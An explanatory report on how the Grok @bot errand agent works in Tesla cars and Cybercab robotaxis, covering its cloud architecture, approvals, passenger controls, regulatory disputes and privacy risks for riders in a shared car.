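Grok then has to interpret the request. According to 华尔街见闻, Grok Bot in a Tesla uses Grok Voice, the assistant's existing speech system. Tesla says on its support page that xAI processes conversations with Grok and that the car needs a data connection. So at least some of the speech processing probably happens on remote servers.

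Grok then has to recognise that "make it cooler" is a command for the car and "order my usual coffee" is an errand for a bot. This step is the least well understood. The name "@bot" probably comes from X, where, according to SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions*, people tag @bot to hand a post to their bot. Passengers may not need to say "@bot", because in IT之家's account of a coffee order, the driver just asked Grok.

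The same SpaceXAI page, updated on 12 November 2026, lists Grok Bot's desktop and phone apps, X and the workplace chat service Slack as places where people can talk to it. The list omits Teslas, although the feature had been in private cars for seven weeks. According to the page, people sign in to Grok Bot with an account from Cursor, the programming-tool company. To find the right bots, the car must therefore match the passenger's Grok account to a Cursor account. Users can link the two accounts, and the car probably uses that link.

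Grok may also need to send the bot the car's location. The bot's browser runs in a data centre, so a search for "coffee near me" could return shops hundreds of miles away. Grok already uses the car's location for navigation, so it could pass the location on or choose the shop itself.

### The computer in the cloud

Grok Bot runs in Cursor's cloud. InfoQ reported that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor shortly before the product came out. According to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, each user gets a dedicated virtual machine, a computer created in software with its own memory and operating system. The machine has a web browser, a command line and file storage.

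Cursor calls its desktop and phone apps "thin clients". They show the conversation and collect approvals, while the work happens elsewhere. A Tesla is probably a thin client too, supplying a microphone, a speaker and a screen.

The car's processor has little influence on how quickly a bot completes an errand, because the bot does not run on it. If the car loses its signal in a tunnel, the passenger temporarily can't talk to the bot, but the bot can continue the errand.

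Judging from how Grok Bot works on phones and laptops, the errand can also continue after the ride ends. The passenger could probably follow it on a phone.

The errand still depends on the cloud service. A bot cannot finish its turn while its computer is unreachable, and it stops when the user's weekly allowance runs out unless the user has agreed to pay for more.

### The model behind the bot

When Grok Bot launched in August, Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* noted that SpaceXAI did not appear to have disclosed which AI models it used. SpaceXAI has since explained that Grok Bot picks a model for each task, either SpaceXAI's own or another company's. Users cannot choose the model or see which one handled a request.

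SpaceXAI mentions Opus 5.5 in its explanation as a model that might receive a task. Opus is a line of models from Anthropic, a competitor, so a passenger may speak to Grok while another company's model plans the errand. It is unclear whether requests from cars follow the same rule, but SpaceXAI has not announced an exception.

### Reaching a service through a connector

A bot can reach an outside service through a connector or by operating its website. Grok Bot's own menus call connectors "apps".

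With a connector, the bot sends a structured request, such as "list Thursday's events", and gets structured data back. According to SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps*, the account keys stay on Cursor's connector system, which makes the request for the bot, so the bot never handles them.

A connector can do only what the user's own account can do, and sometimes less. With Google Calendar, for example, a bot can manage events and answer invitations, but it can't add a Zoom link because Google does not make its Zoom add-on available to the connector. The Gmail connector can search, read, label, draft and send email, but it works with only one mailbox at a time.

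IT之家 gave these steps for setting up a connector for use in a Tesla:

1. Open the Grok app.
2. Tap the plus icon.
3. Choose to create a new connector.
4. Select the service and sign in by following the instructions on the screen.

Grok Bot can then use the service automatically, according to IT之家. SpaceXAI gives different steps for the Grok Bot app:

1. Open "Connect apps" from the sidebar or, on a phone, by tapping the account picture.
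2. Find the service and add it.
3. Choose "Authorize" or "Authenticate" and sign in with the provider within about ten minutes.
4. Check that the service appears under "Installed".

Adding a service in the Grok Bot app does not sign the user in, so a bot may report that a service is missing even though the user has added it. The user then has to open the service's entry and complete the third step.

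SpaceXAI says connections belong to the account that the user signed in to Grok Bot with, whereas IT之家's steps start in the Grok app, so a connector set up in one may not be available in the other. Testing the connection at home first would help anyone who wants to use the agent in a taxi, especially with a work account. Google and Microsoft let employers block outside apps, and a blocked employee has to wait for an administrator to approve the connection.

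### Operating a website

If a service has no connector, the bot can open the service's website in the cloud computer's browser. It looks at the page, decides what to do, clicks or types, and looks again. Cursor's activity log for company administrators records the number of actions and screenshots in each browser session, which suggests that the bot works largely from pictures of the screen. Users of the Grok Bot app can watch the clicks and typing as they happen.

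Some websites require a step the bot can't complete, such as a passkey, a check that the visitor is human, or approval in a banking app. The bot then asks the user to take control of the cloud computer, complete the step, and hand control back. A taxi passenger could probably do this on a phone, but someone driving a private Tesla would have to stop first.

SpaceXAI says connectors are more reliable than clicking through a website. This is plausible, since a redesign can keep a bot from finding a button, while a structured request does not depend on the page's layout. Some sites also block traffic from cloud computers. The company has not published success rates for either method.

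It has not published speeds either, but connectors are probably faster for most tasks. A bot with a connector needs perhaps one request to find a free hour on Thursday. On a website, it might have to load the calendar, move to the right week and read the screen, with a pause for the model after each action.

A bot can reach far more services through websites than through connectors. The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026) named email, OpenTable for restaurant bookings and Uber Eats for food delivery among the services that Grok Bot could connect to. Many small businesses have a website, but few are likely to have a connector. The bot can also use the browser when a service's connector lacks a function that its website offers.

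Bots generally try the connector first. If a bot reaches the sign-in page of a site that has a connector, it uses the connector or offers to set it up.

### Approval and the spoken result

A separate AI model called Auto Review checks each action before a bot takes it, according to SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. Most actions go ahead without asking the user. If Auto Review flags an action for the user's approval, the bot shows a card with the proposed action and its details, and waits. The user can allow the action once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the bot does not try again until the user sends another message.

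In August, eWeek listed approval policies among the things SpaceXAI had not documented for Grok Bot. The current guide, updated on 23 November, explains much of how they work. Users can write their own rules in plain words, such as "ask first before sending any external email". If a rule to ask conflicts with a rule to go ahead, the bot asks. Users can also switch off Auto Review, and the bot then acts without these checks.

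If the user has saved a bank card in Vault, Grok Bot's store for logins and payment cards, the bot can pay at checkout without separate approval each time, so a purchase may not produce an approval card. SpaceXAI advises people who want to approve every payment not to save a bank card there.

It is also unclear how approval works by voice. In the app, the user taps a button on the card. If the user sends a new message instead, the card closes and the bot does not take the action. In a car, the system might mistake a spoken "yes" for a new message, so it needs some way to recognize it as an answer. Grok may read the card aloud and handle the reply, or the passenger may have to open the phone app.

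The time limits suit a taxi ride fairly well. A card from a chat request stays open until the user responds, while one from background work expires after 30 minutes. If SpaceXAI treats a spoken request like a chat message, a passenger could leave the car and approve the action an hour later.

Grok probably announces the result of a short errand in the car. A longer errand may finish after the passenger has left, and the result would then appear in the conversation on the passenger's other devices. Grok could also speak the result there, because the Grok Bot apps support live voice conversations and bots can send voice memos.

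Passengers can probably also correct an errand before it is finished. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* says users can send another instruction while a bot is working. In a car, a passenger might ask for oat milk after the bot opens the menu but before it pays.

### Memory, saved routines and several bots

To handle a request like "my usual coffee", a bot draws on its memory, which can hold stable preferences, the bot's role and summaries of earlier work, according to SpaceXAI. Most of this memory is separate for each bot, but all of a user's bots share a few facts, such as the person's name and time zone. A coffee order in a shopping bot's memory may therefore be missing from that of the same user's calendar bot.

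Cursor advises users not to rely on a bot's memory for facts that change, and to have the bot check the source again before an important decision. For example, a bot could remember a user's favourite drink, which rarely changes, but it should look up the drink's price and the shop's opening hours.

At launch, SpaceXAI called any saved workflow a "routine". Its documentation now uses "skill" for instructions for a task, and "routine" for a workflow that a particular bot runs on a schedule or after an event. Where the feature is available, a user can record up to ten minutes of work in the browser, and the bot turns the recording into a draft skill.

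A commuter could teach a bot to order coffee this way and then have it run the order at eight every weekday. SpaceXAI does not describe a routine that starts when a taxi ride begins. With a fixed time, the bot would order the coffee even if the taxi came late.

Several bots can share a larger job. Each has its own screen on the user's cloud computer and can operate one website at a time, so two bots can work on two websites at once. They share files and browser sessions, so one can continue from what another has saved. If a passenger asks to have their inbox cleared and tomorrow's meetings rescheduled, a "chief of staff" bot could assign the email to one bot and the calendar to another. This example relies on an inference that Cybercab passengers can use several bots.

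### The coffee order, step by step

The coffee order is the most detailed example of the agent at work in a Tesla, but reports disagree about how much of it happened. IT之家 wrote that early users had demonstrated it, while Jin presented it as a practical scenario that Sawyer Merritt had described. This report treats the steps below as demonstrated, based on IT之家's account. They all took place in a private car running FSD, and reports do not describe anyone ordering coffee this way in a Cybercab.

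**Choosing the shop.** In the demonstration, the driver asked for his usual iced coffee from a nearby Starbucks, and Grok planned a route to one. In a Cybercab, the passenger would already have booked a ride to a particular destination. The nearest shop might be a mile in the wrong direction, so Grok would have to find one close to the drop-off point unless the passenger changed the destination. It would also need to know where the ride ends. Grok may be able to get this from the car, but if not, the passenger can say it.

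**Confirming the order.** Grok confirmed the drink and the price before placing the order. This step was also demonstrated, but IT之家 does not make clear whether Grok waited for the driver to say yes or only told him what it was about to buy. Grok Bot's payment rules would allow either with a saved card. This step should be the same in a Cybercab, except that the passenger can check the order on a phone.

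**Placing the order.** Grok demonstrably submitted the order, but the method is unknown. It may have used a connector or clicked through the menu on the Starbucks website. It could have paid with a card saved in Vault, a connected digital wallet or payment details already stored with Starbucks. None of this depends on the car, so the step should work the same way in a Cybercab. Merritt's Amazon request shows that the agent can at least fill a shopping cart from a Tesla taxi.

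**Arriving.** In the one demonstrated case, the drink was on the pickup counter by the time the car had parked, though a short queue may have helped. If the agent ordered immediately on a 40-minute journey, a hot drink would probably be cold on arrival, and an iced drink like this one would probably be watery. To time the order well, the agent needs the expected arrival time and an estimate of how long the shop will take. There is no information in the reports on whether it used either.

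The last step would differ most in a Cybercab. The owner of a private car can stop to collect the drink and then drive on, but a taxi passenger's ride to the office ends there. Unless there is a Starbucks within walking distance, having the coffee delivered would be easier. The News International listed orders through the delivery service DoorDash among the things drivers could request, so a passenger might ask the agent to send the coffee to the office. The agent would then have to time the delivery for the passenger's arrival.

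## What a passenger and the agent can control in a car without a steering wheel

A Cybercab passenger can choose the destination, stop the ride early and adjust the cabin, but cannot drive. Grok @bot probably controls less of the car than the passenger does. It may be able to order a coffee, but Tesla has not described any way for it to send the taxi to the coffee shop.

The table separates three kinds of control. Driving means steering, speed, braking and the choice of roads. Trip choices are the destination and any early stop. Cabin settings include temperature, seats and music.

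| Kind of control | Cybercab passenger | Grok in a private Tesla | Grok in a Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None | Does not drive, but may change some driving settings | No known access |
| Trip choices | Destination by app; early stop by touchscreen, app, Stop button or door lever | Can set and change the destination | No known access |
| Cabin settings | Touchscreen, app and window switches | Climate, music and other functions | Probably some, such as climate |

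### Touchscreen, app and emergency controls

Passengers enter a destination in the Robotaxi app when they book, and they have to use the app to change it during the ride, according to Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026). The touchscreen shows the car's progress and expected arrival time, but Tesla does not list a destination control among its functions. A second passenger can stop the car from the touchscreen, but would presumably need the phone of the person who booked to change the destination.

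To stop early when there is no emergency, the passenger touches "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app. The car then looks for a safe place at the side of the road, which may take longer on a highway. Pressing the physical Stop button between the ceiling lights also tells the car to pull over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to Tesla's support staff. One page of Tesla's instructions reserves this button for emergencies, but another lists it as an alternative to "Pull Over" when there is no immediate danger.

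As a last resort, a passenger can stop the car by pulling the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically and ends the trip, and the car stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed it may pull over instead. A light pull during the ride does not stop the car. Tesla warns that misusing these emergency methods can cause an accident, and tells passengers to pull the lever all the way up only if they are in imminent danger or the car has not pulled over when asked.

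The passenger asks for a stop, and the driving software determines where and how the car stops. None of these controls works the brakes directly.

Other people and events can also stop the car. According to The Autopian's *The First Responder’s Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*, Tesla designed the Cybercab to pull over for an emergency vehicle following it with lights and sirens on, and to respond to first responders' hand signals. It also tries to pull over if it has connectivity or hardware problems, so a fault that cuts off a conversation with Grok could also end the ride. After a collision, the car should stop, unlock its doors and connect to Tesla's support staff, who can call 911.

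Tesla's remote staff sometimes have more control than the passenger. Electrek reported that in August, before the Cybercab joined the service, a robotaxi rider said support had "manually" driven the car to the destination. Electrek took this as a sign that the service still relied on people to finish some rides.

Passengers have the most freedom in the cabin. They can set the temperature and fan speed and adjust the seats from the touchscreen. The app also controls the climate and seats, as well as the colour of the accent lights. The windows have physical switches, but passengers cannot open them fully or turn the climate system off completely, partly because the car needs airflow to maintain visibility.

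### What Grok can control

Grok does not drive Tesla's cars. Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) reported that in June xAI began sending the cars a new Grok model, about three times the size of the previous one. The update did not change FSD, a separate system, so it can improve Grok's conversation but not the car's driving.

In a private Tesla, a driver can ask Grok to navigate to a destination, and FSD, when it is on, follows the route. Grok can therefore influence where the car goes without steering it. Teslarati also reported that Grok could handle driving settings and preferences for how the car operates. Tesla's own list of functions is more limited and includes a search of the Controls panel, so in some cases Grok may only find a setting for the driver rather than change it.

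Musk has said that drivers will be able to direct FSD through Grok. A driver could presumably ask for a particular lane or parking space, not just a destination. However, this plan is for cars with drivers, and taxi passengers may not be able to do the same.

Tesla has not said that Grok can change a Cybercab's destination or make it pull over. In its rider guide, Tesla tells passengers to use the app to change their destination and does not mention Grok, but the guide dates from five weeks before the agent's release, so the omission proves little. Still, none of the errands that journalists have linked to the agent in robotaxis involves the trip itself.

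Support for requests such as "take me to the airport instead" would be a natural addition, since Grok has edited destinations in private cars since December 2025. In a taxi, Tesla would also have to check that the airport was inside the service area, and probably recalculate the fare and ask the passenger to accept it.

Grok Bot is also unlikely to manage this indirectly through a website, because passengers change the destination in a phone app.

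*Tesla Bot*, by Matt, offers a ready-made bot that owners of private Teslas can add to Grok Bot to control their own car's climate, charging, locks and navigation. An owner could use it to warm up the car from a desk, for example. SpaceXAI labels the bot as the work of a third-party user.

To set up the bot, owners of older Model S and Model X cars only have to log in, but owners of most other models need to create an app with access to Tesla's system for outside developers and tap a key card at the car. After the bot locks the car or changes the climate control or charging, it checks the car's status to see whether the command worked.

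The Cybercab is not on the bot's list of supported models. Even if the developer added it, a taxi passenger could not use the bot to control a robotaxi, because the passenger doesn't have the owner's account and key card. The bot could be useful to private Cybercab owners if Tesla allows that kind of access.

Cabin settings are the one area of a Cybercab where Grok probably has some control. Tribuna reports that the car has had voice functions for the cabin since September. Tesla has not published a list of these functions for the Cybercab, so it is unclear whether Grok can also move the seats or open the doors. Opening the doors would need more care than changing the music, because Tesla tells passengers not to open them before the car has stopped except in an emergency.

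Mistakes with cabin settings are usually easy to correct. If Grok mishears a temperature, the passenger can change it on the touchscreen. But a misheard destination could take the passenger across the city, which is a good reason to require a tap in the app or a clear confirmation before the car changes route.

### Whether an agent suits a driverless car

Wilson wrote that Tesla expects Grok @bot to change how passengers use their travel time. The main argument for an agent in a driverless car is that passengers can give an errand their full attention without making the ride less safe. A driver who checks an email draft takes attention away from the road, which is dangerous. In a Cybercab, nobody has to watch the road, and a passenger who saw a hazard would have no brake to press.

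In private Teslas, by contrast, FSD is a Level 2 system, according to *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) by the blogger dshr, a critic of the company. A Level 2 system assists a driver, who must stay behind the wheel at all times, notice when the software is about to make a mistake, and take over.

The coffee order in September took place in such a car, in city traffic. Speaking to Grok let the driver keep his eyes on the road, but he still had to listen to the order and decide whether it was right. If FSD had made a mistake then, he would have had to deal with the mistake and the order at the same time.

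Some drivers may already treat the time they spend supervising FSD as free time. Teslarati praised Grok as a way to learn about a subject while FSD took care of "the major automotive responsibilities", but the driver is still responsible for supervising.

An agent can also be more distracting than a simple voice assistant, because a job like clearing an inbox may involve a long series of questions, while "Make it cooler" takes a couple of seconds and rarely needs a follow-up. Drivers can avoid this by saving such jobs for when they have parked, or by giving them to the agent before leaving and reviewing the results on arrival.

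The attention argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a Cybercab to a supervised Tesla for running errands, but a weaker reason to build the agent into the car. Cybercab passengers have both hands free and can use Grok Bot on a phone, where they can read a draft before approving it. Talking to the car is most valuable to people who should not look at a screen, usually drivers.

For most people, the advantage of an agent in the car over a phone is probably convenience. The exceptions include passengers who feel sick when they read in a moving car and those who find a phone difficult to use. The agent may also be able to use the expected arrival time, for example to warn someone that the passenger is running late.

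Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area have a supervising driver, who watches the road while the passenger can run errands. The passenger's conversation with Grok probably distracts the driver about as much as a phone call in the back seat would.

Cybercab passengers still have some reason to pay attention to the ride. The car may take a strange route or miss the drop-off point, and a passenger who notices early can change the destination or get out.

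### The 70-minute detour

A ride in Austin in September showed how little influence passengers have over the route. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that a rider booked a Cybercab from the 99 Ranch Market to the Domain, a shopping district about ten minutes away by highway. Both are in north Austin, but the car went far south through East Austin, and the trip took 70 minutes.

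The passenger agreed with other riders' explanation for the detour. Tesla's robotaxis did not use Austin highways such as MoPac and US-183, and riders said they also avoided street-level rail crossings, so the car followed a commuter rail line south until it reached a bridge over the tracks. 快科技's *10分钟的行程 特斯拉Cybercab无人出租车带乘客绕路跑了70分钟* (2026) noted that the restrictions applied to the whole fleet, because Tesla's Model Y taxis ran the same software.

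This account comes from one passenger's Reddit post, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The explanation is plausible because the service was known to avoid highways at the time.

The passenger was joking when he titled his post "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour", since he could have ended the ride at any point. The fare was $20, roughly the market rate. Lambert pointed out that the app showed an estimated price before booking but no travel time, so a rider learned how long the trip would take only after getting in. A rider who then decided to leave had to find another ride from wherever the car had pulled over.

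The passenger could choose the pickup point and destination but not the route. Tesla's guide doesn't describe any way to ask for a faster one, whereas a human taxi driver could have taken the highway when the passenger asked.

Contacting support may not help either. 快科技 reported that in August a Tesla brand ambassador in Texas booked a 2.3-mile robotaxi trip and saw an estimate of 66 minutes. Support staff blamed a software fault. The estimate fell to 16 minutes for a while, but the route stayed the same and the estimate rose again to 57. Staff could see the problem but said they could not assign another car. The ambassador's group changed the destination, got out early and took an Uber.

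Another passenger, a Tesla owner who posts as TexasTSLA, had trouble with the drop-off on two rides the same day in August. On one, the car missed the drop-off point, and remote staff had to take over to complete the trip. On the other, the car kept passing the destination without stopping, so his group got out and walked.

Pulling over can be difficult too, and a button that requests it is useful only if the car can find a safe place to stop. During a ride in Dallas in April, TexasTSLA's robotaxi missed an exit and ended up on a highway, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*. The car sped up to keep pace with traffic moving at 80 to 90 miles per hour, then suddenly slowed to look for somewhere to stop.

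Grok @bot would not have solved the passenger's problem in September, even if it had been in the taxis. If the passenger had linked the right accounts, it could have told a friend that he would be late or moved a restaurant booking. It might also have helped him look for another ride. But it had no known way to speed up the slow trip by putting the Cybercab on a highway.

### Whether the Cybercab meets federal standards

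In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They do not need federal approval of a design before selling the car, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable standards and therefore needs no exemption.

The dispute is about which standards apply. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant to cover a car that does all the driving itself. This argument has some merit, since a rear-view mirror has little use in a car without a driver.

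The wording of some standards is harder for Tesla to reconcile with the Cybercab, which has no brake pedal. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) cites the rule that "service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) reports that in June the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving. The proposal suggests that the department thinks the current rule covers such vehicles, although Tesla could reply that the change would merely clarify the rule.

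An exemption would let Tesla deploy a limited number of cars that do not meet every standard. Amazon-owned Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no manual controls, may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under the exemption announced in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Tesla registered more than 1,100 Cybercabs in Texas in about three months, so the same limit could soon restrict its growth.

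Zoox first tried the approach Tesla is using now. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* reports that Zoox certified its own vehicle in 2022 and spent about two years in a standoff with NHTSA before agreeing to seek an exemption. Tesla has one advantage Zoox lacked, because NHTSA is now rewriting the rules. The agency now also allows an exemption to cover vehicles built before it was granted, which could help Tesla if it had to seek an exemption too.

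NHTSA opened its inquiry, an audit query, on 3 September, the day paid Cybercab rides began. The agency said in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it would examine the data behind Tesla's certification and how much Tesla had relied on treating certain standards as inapplicable.

A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. Lambert reported that failing to answer fully and truthfully could bring penalties of up to $139 million. Among other things, the agency asked about mirrors, turn signals and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car.

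Tesla had until 30 September to reply and asked for eight more weeks, but NHTSA extended the deadline only to 30 October. Tesla replied, Rivers reported, but marked the entire file confidential, so the public cannot judge its argument. IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) reported that no further news of the inquiry had emerged by 3 December.

The rules may change before NHTSA reaches a conclusion. IT之家 reported that the agency had proposed revisions to six standards and that its head, Jonathan Morrison, expected final rules soon. One proposal would let vehicles such as the Cybercab control their turn signals and hazard lights automatically. The existing standards apply until the revisions are final.

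Tesla plans to introduce the Cybercab in Miami on 10 December, which would make Miami the first city outside Texas to have it.

### School zones and Texas law

NHTSA is also considering a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. Someone petitioned the agency on 23 September to investigate, and on 9 October NHTSA began evaluating whether to grant the request. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) called the evaluation a probe, but it is at an earlier stage than a full defect investigation.

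The petition covers both the Cybercab and the Model Y taxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries. The agency does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. The evidence is thin so far, but a few videos could reveal a fault in software that the whole fleet uses.

Texas has separate rules for operating driverless vehicles. Tesla still runs its service there under Senate Bill 2807, which created a process in which the company certifies itself. Teslarati reported that Tesla completed this process for its Model Y taxis months before the Cybercab's launch and then added the Cybercab to the same authorisation.

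Teslarati concluded that this made the Cybercab legally recognised for commercial use on Texas roads. That recognition applies only under state law, so Texas can permit Tesla to run the service while NHTSA questions whether Tesla should have certified the car as meeting federal standards.

None of these matters concerns Grok @bot. NHTSA's audit is about the car's equipment and certification, the school-zone petition is about its automated driving, and the Texas requirements that Teslarati lists cover driving capability, insurance and vehicle records. A decision against the Cybercab could mean passengers can use the agent in fewer cars, but it would not change what the agent may do in their accounts. If Tesla later lets passengers direct the car through Grok, NHTSA would have a clearer reason to examine how the car handles spoken commands.

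## Personal accounts in a shared car

A robotaxi carries a series of strangers, each of whom may use their own email, calendar and saved bank card in the car. The car has to connect each rider to the right accounts and disconnect them before the next rider gets in. If a rider stays signed in, a stranger could see their email, whereas in a family car it would more likely be a relative.

Sign-ins are also far more frequent in a taxi than in a private car, whose owner may sign in to Grok once and stay signed in for months. If a taxi makes 20 trips a day and every rider signs in to their own Grok account, the car opens and closes about 7,300 signed-in sessions a year. Across more than a thousand cars, even a very rare failure would affect someone.

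### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Identification determines whose account the car uses. Authentication checks that the person in the car is the account holder. Authorisation sets what the agent may do in that account. The difference matters when someone steals an unlocked phone and takes a ride with it. The car would pick the phone owner's account for the thief, and the agent would then do whatever the owner had authorised.

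Tesla's service first identifies riders by the Tesla account they book with. The Robotaxi app also takes the rider's profile photo and payment details from that account, according to Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features*.

Authentication depends mainly on the rider's phone. According to Tesla's rider guide, a Cybercab opens a door when it detects the phone of the person who booked. Detecting the phone is good evidence that it is nearby, but weaker evidence of who is carrying it.

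Riders set most of Grok's permissions before the trip, when they link services to it and choose what it may do in each one. If a rider has never let Grok change their calendar, nobody in the taxi can use Grok to delete that rider's meetings.

### How a Grok profile reaches the car

The Grok profile belongs to a SpaceXAI account, not to the Tesla account that a rider books with. Neither company appears to have explained how a taxi gets access to the profile.

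Riders may link the two accounts once and have their profile load on every trip, or they may sign in on each ride, such as by scanning a code on the touchscreen with a phone. Some entertainment in Cybercabs already works the second way, since Tesla warns that media services may ask riders to log in with their own accounts. Automatic loading would suit a ten-minute trip better, but it would also open riders' accounts on trips when they didn't intend to use them.

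Tribuna reports that the car signs passengers out as soon as they get out, so that later passengers cannot access the previous rider's data, purchases or conversations. No other outlet appears to have reported this, but it is consistent with Tesla's promise that the car removes media account data when the trip ends.

Cybercab riders get out and collect their luggage before completing the trip in the app, which closes the doors. In older instructions, Tesla told riders that the trip ended automatically once they had left and shut the door. If Grok's sign-out waited for the app, a rider who walked away without using their phone could leave the doors open and their account signed in. Signing the rider out on exit, as Tribuna describes, avoids this if the car detects the exit correctly. A car that relied on the phone to detect the exit could miss it if the rider left the phone on the seat.

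### What sign-out leaves running

Signing out ends the car's access to the account. It does not delete anything in the cloud or stop the bots there. The following all remain:

- errands that a bot has already started
- the bots' memory and saved files
- the conversation history
- the connectors, which keep their permission to use Gmail, Amazon or other services
- any bank card the user has saved for the bots

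The next passenger should not be able to see any of this, because it stays in the previous rider's account. But Constellation Research noted that Grok Bot separates users from each other without separating a single user's bots. If sign-out failed, the next passenger might be able to access the work of all the previous rider's bots, not just the one that rider had spoken to.

To withdraw access completely, a rider has to use their own phone or computer to disconnect the service. This does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as placing an order or sending an email.

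### A companion speaks a command

Suppose a rider has signed in and a friend in the other seat says, "Hey Grok, move her two o'clock to Friday." The rider's phone opened the door and the car is using her account, but neither identifies who is speaking.

Grok would need to recognise the rider's voice to refuse the command. Some home speakers can tell household members apart by voice, though a good recording may fool them. Neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI appears to have said that Grok does this in a taxi.

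Approval steps help only if the right person approves. If Grok asks aloud whether to go ahead, the friend can say yes as easily as the rider can. Paying with a saved card may not require approval. Payments and outgoing messages would be safest if they had to be confirmed on the rider's own phone, because the friend would have to pick it up and unlock it first.

The main danger is probably a joke or a misunderstanding rather than theft. A 2025 version of Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* provides for a rider travelling with guests, not for strangers sharing a trip, so a second voice in the car usually belongs to someone the rider knows. Confusion is more likely in a Model Y than in a Cybercab, since the same rules allow up to three passengers in a Model Y.

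### Private email read aloud

Grok can reveal private information even when the right person is signed in and gives the command, and the agent carries it out correctly. For example, a rider might ask for new messages while sharing the car with a colleague, who then hears Grok read out a medical result or a job offer.

Showing the message on the touchscreen would not help much, because both seats face the same screen. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the supervising driver would also hear the message. Tesla's support staff might hear it too if the rider had called them, since they talk to riders through the cabin's microphone and speakers.

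Riders can keep an email's contents from the other passenger by reading it on a phone or asking Grok only who sent it. Tesla could also have Grok ask before reading email aloud when both seats are occupied, since the Cybercab already uses its cabin camera to detect how many people are aboard. Tesla has not announced such a feature.

### A job that outlasts the ride

A taxi could expose a rider's private information if it stays linked to the rider's bot after the trip. For example, a rider might ask the bot to find a table for six and get out before the bot has finished. The taxi might then announce the restaurant and the time to the next passenger, or ask that passenger to approve a deposit.

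The sign-out that Tribuna describes would prevent both, because the car would lose access to the conversation. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with an errand still unfinished when the ride ends. Merritt's Amazon request doesn't show what would happen, because it finished during his ride.

Riders who change their mind after leaving the taxi also cannot cancel by voice. They have to open the app to stop the bot.

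### A ride booked for someone else

Tesla's rules forbid booking a ride for another person and require the person who booked to stay with their guests throughout the ride. Tesla wrote this version of the rules before the Cybercab entered service and may have changed them since. If the requirement to stay still applies, it is useful for Grok because it keeps the account holder in the car.

Some people will presumably break this rule. A daughter might book a car for her father and stay at home. The door would not open automatically without her phone there, but it also has a button on the outside. On its general support page, Tesla tells riders to start the trip in the app, which the father would not have. But the Cybercab's start button is on the touchscreen, so he could press it himself.

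If Grok loads the profile of whoever booked the ride, a father whose daughter booked his ride could be talking to an assistant with access to her email. If Grok requires a separate sign-in, he would get his own account or none. Tesla could remove the risk by loading a profile only while the booker's phone is in the cabin.

### Who receives the data

Tesla, SpaceXAI, and the shops and email providers the agent uses each keep their own records. The April 2026 version of Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* covers only the taxi. It predates Grok @bot and mentions neither Grok nor SpaceXAI.

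| Data | Who receives it | Connection to the rider | Retention and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking, payment, location and trip | Tesla | Tesla links it to the rider's account | Tesla keeps it as long as necessary, with no fixed period |
| Touchscreen use | Tesla | Tesla says it does not link this to the account | Tesla may use it to improve the service |
| Cabin camera | Tesla, mainly for support and emergencies | Tesla does not link the optional analytics to the account | Riders choose whether to share analytics |
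| Cabin sound for support and safety | Tesla | Tesla links audio from support calls to the account | Riders choose whether to share more for product improvement |
| Requests to Grok | SpaceXAI | Grok links them to a signed-in user's account | SpaceXAI may train on them unless the user opts out |
| Bots' files and memory | SpaceXAI, through Cursor's cloud | They belong to the user's account | Users can opt out of training |
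| Orders, emails and appointments | The shop or service involved | They appear in the user's account there | Each service sets its own terms |

Tesla collects more identifiable information about a taxi trip than about a drive in a private car. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* states that, by default, the company does not link owners' driving data to their identity. It cannot do the same for taxi riders because it needs to know whom to pick up and charge.

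The cabin camera is off for most of the ride, except to check occupancy. After the ride, Tesla uses it to look for dirt and lost belongings. The touchscreen shows a green symbol when the camera is active and an orange one when the microphone is. Riders in the invitation-only early access programme had less privacy, because Tesla collected analytics from the camera and microphone by default.

Tesla's descriptions of the microphone no longer match the car. According to the April notice, the microphone transmits audio only when a rider contacts support or in a safety event, but at least some of what a rider says to Grok also has to leave the car. Tesla may have meant the sentence to cover only its own sound detection, but that leaves riders with an incomplete description. Tesla's documents also differ on safety events. In the notice, Tesla says it cannot receive the sound unless the rider has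 opted in, but in its September rider guide it says a safety event can send Tesla audio linked to the account.

SpaceXAI can take up to 30 days to remove conversations that a user deletes, according to *Private Chat Queued For Deletion Up To 30 Days*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. This delay is common. ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days* counts comparable provisions at 275 of 352 platforms. Grok also has a Private Chat mode, which xAI says hides the conversation from the user's history and deletes it within the same period. It is unclear whether riders can turn this on in a taxi.

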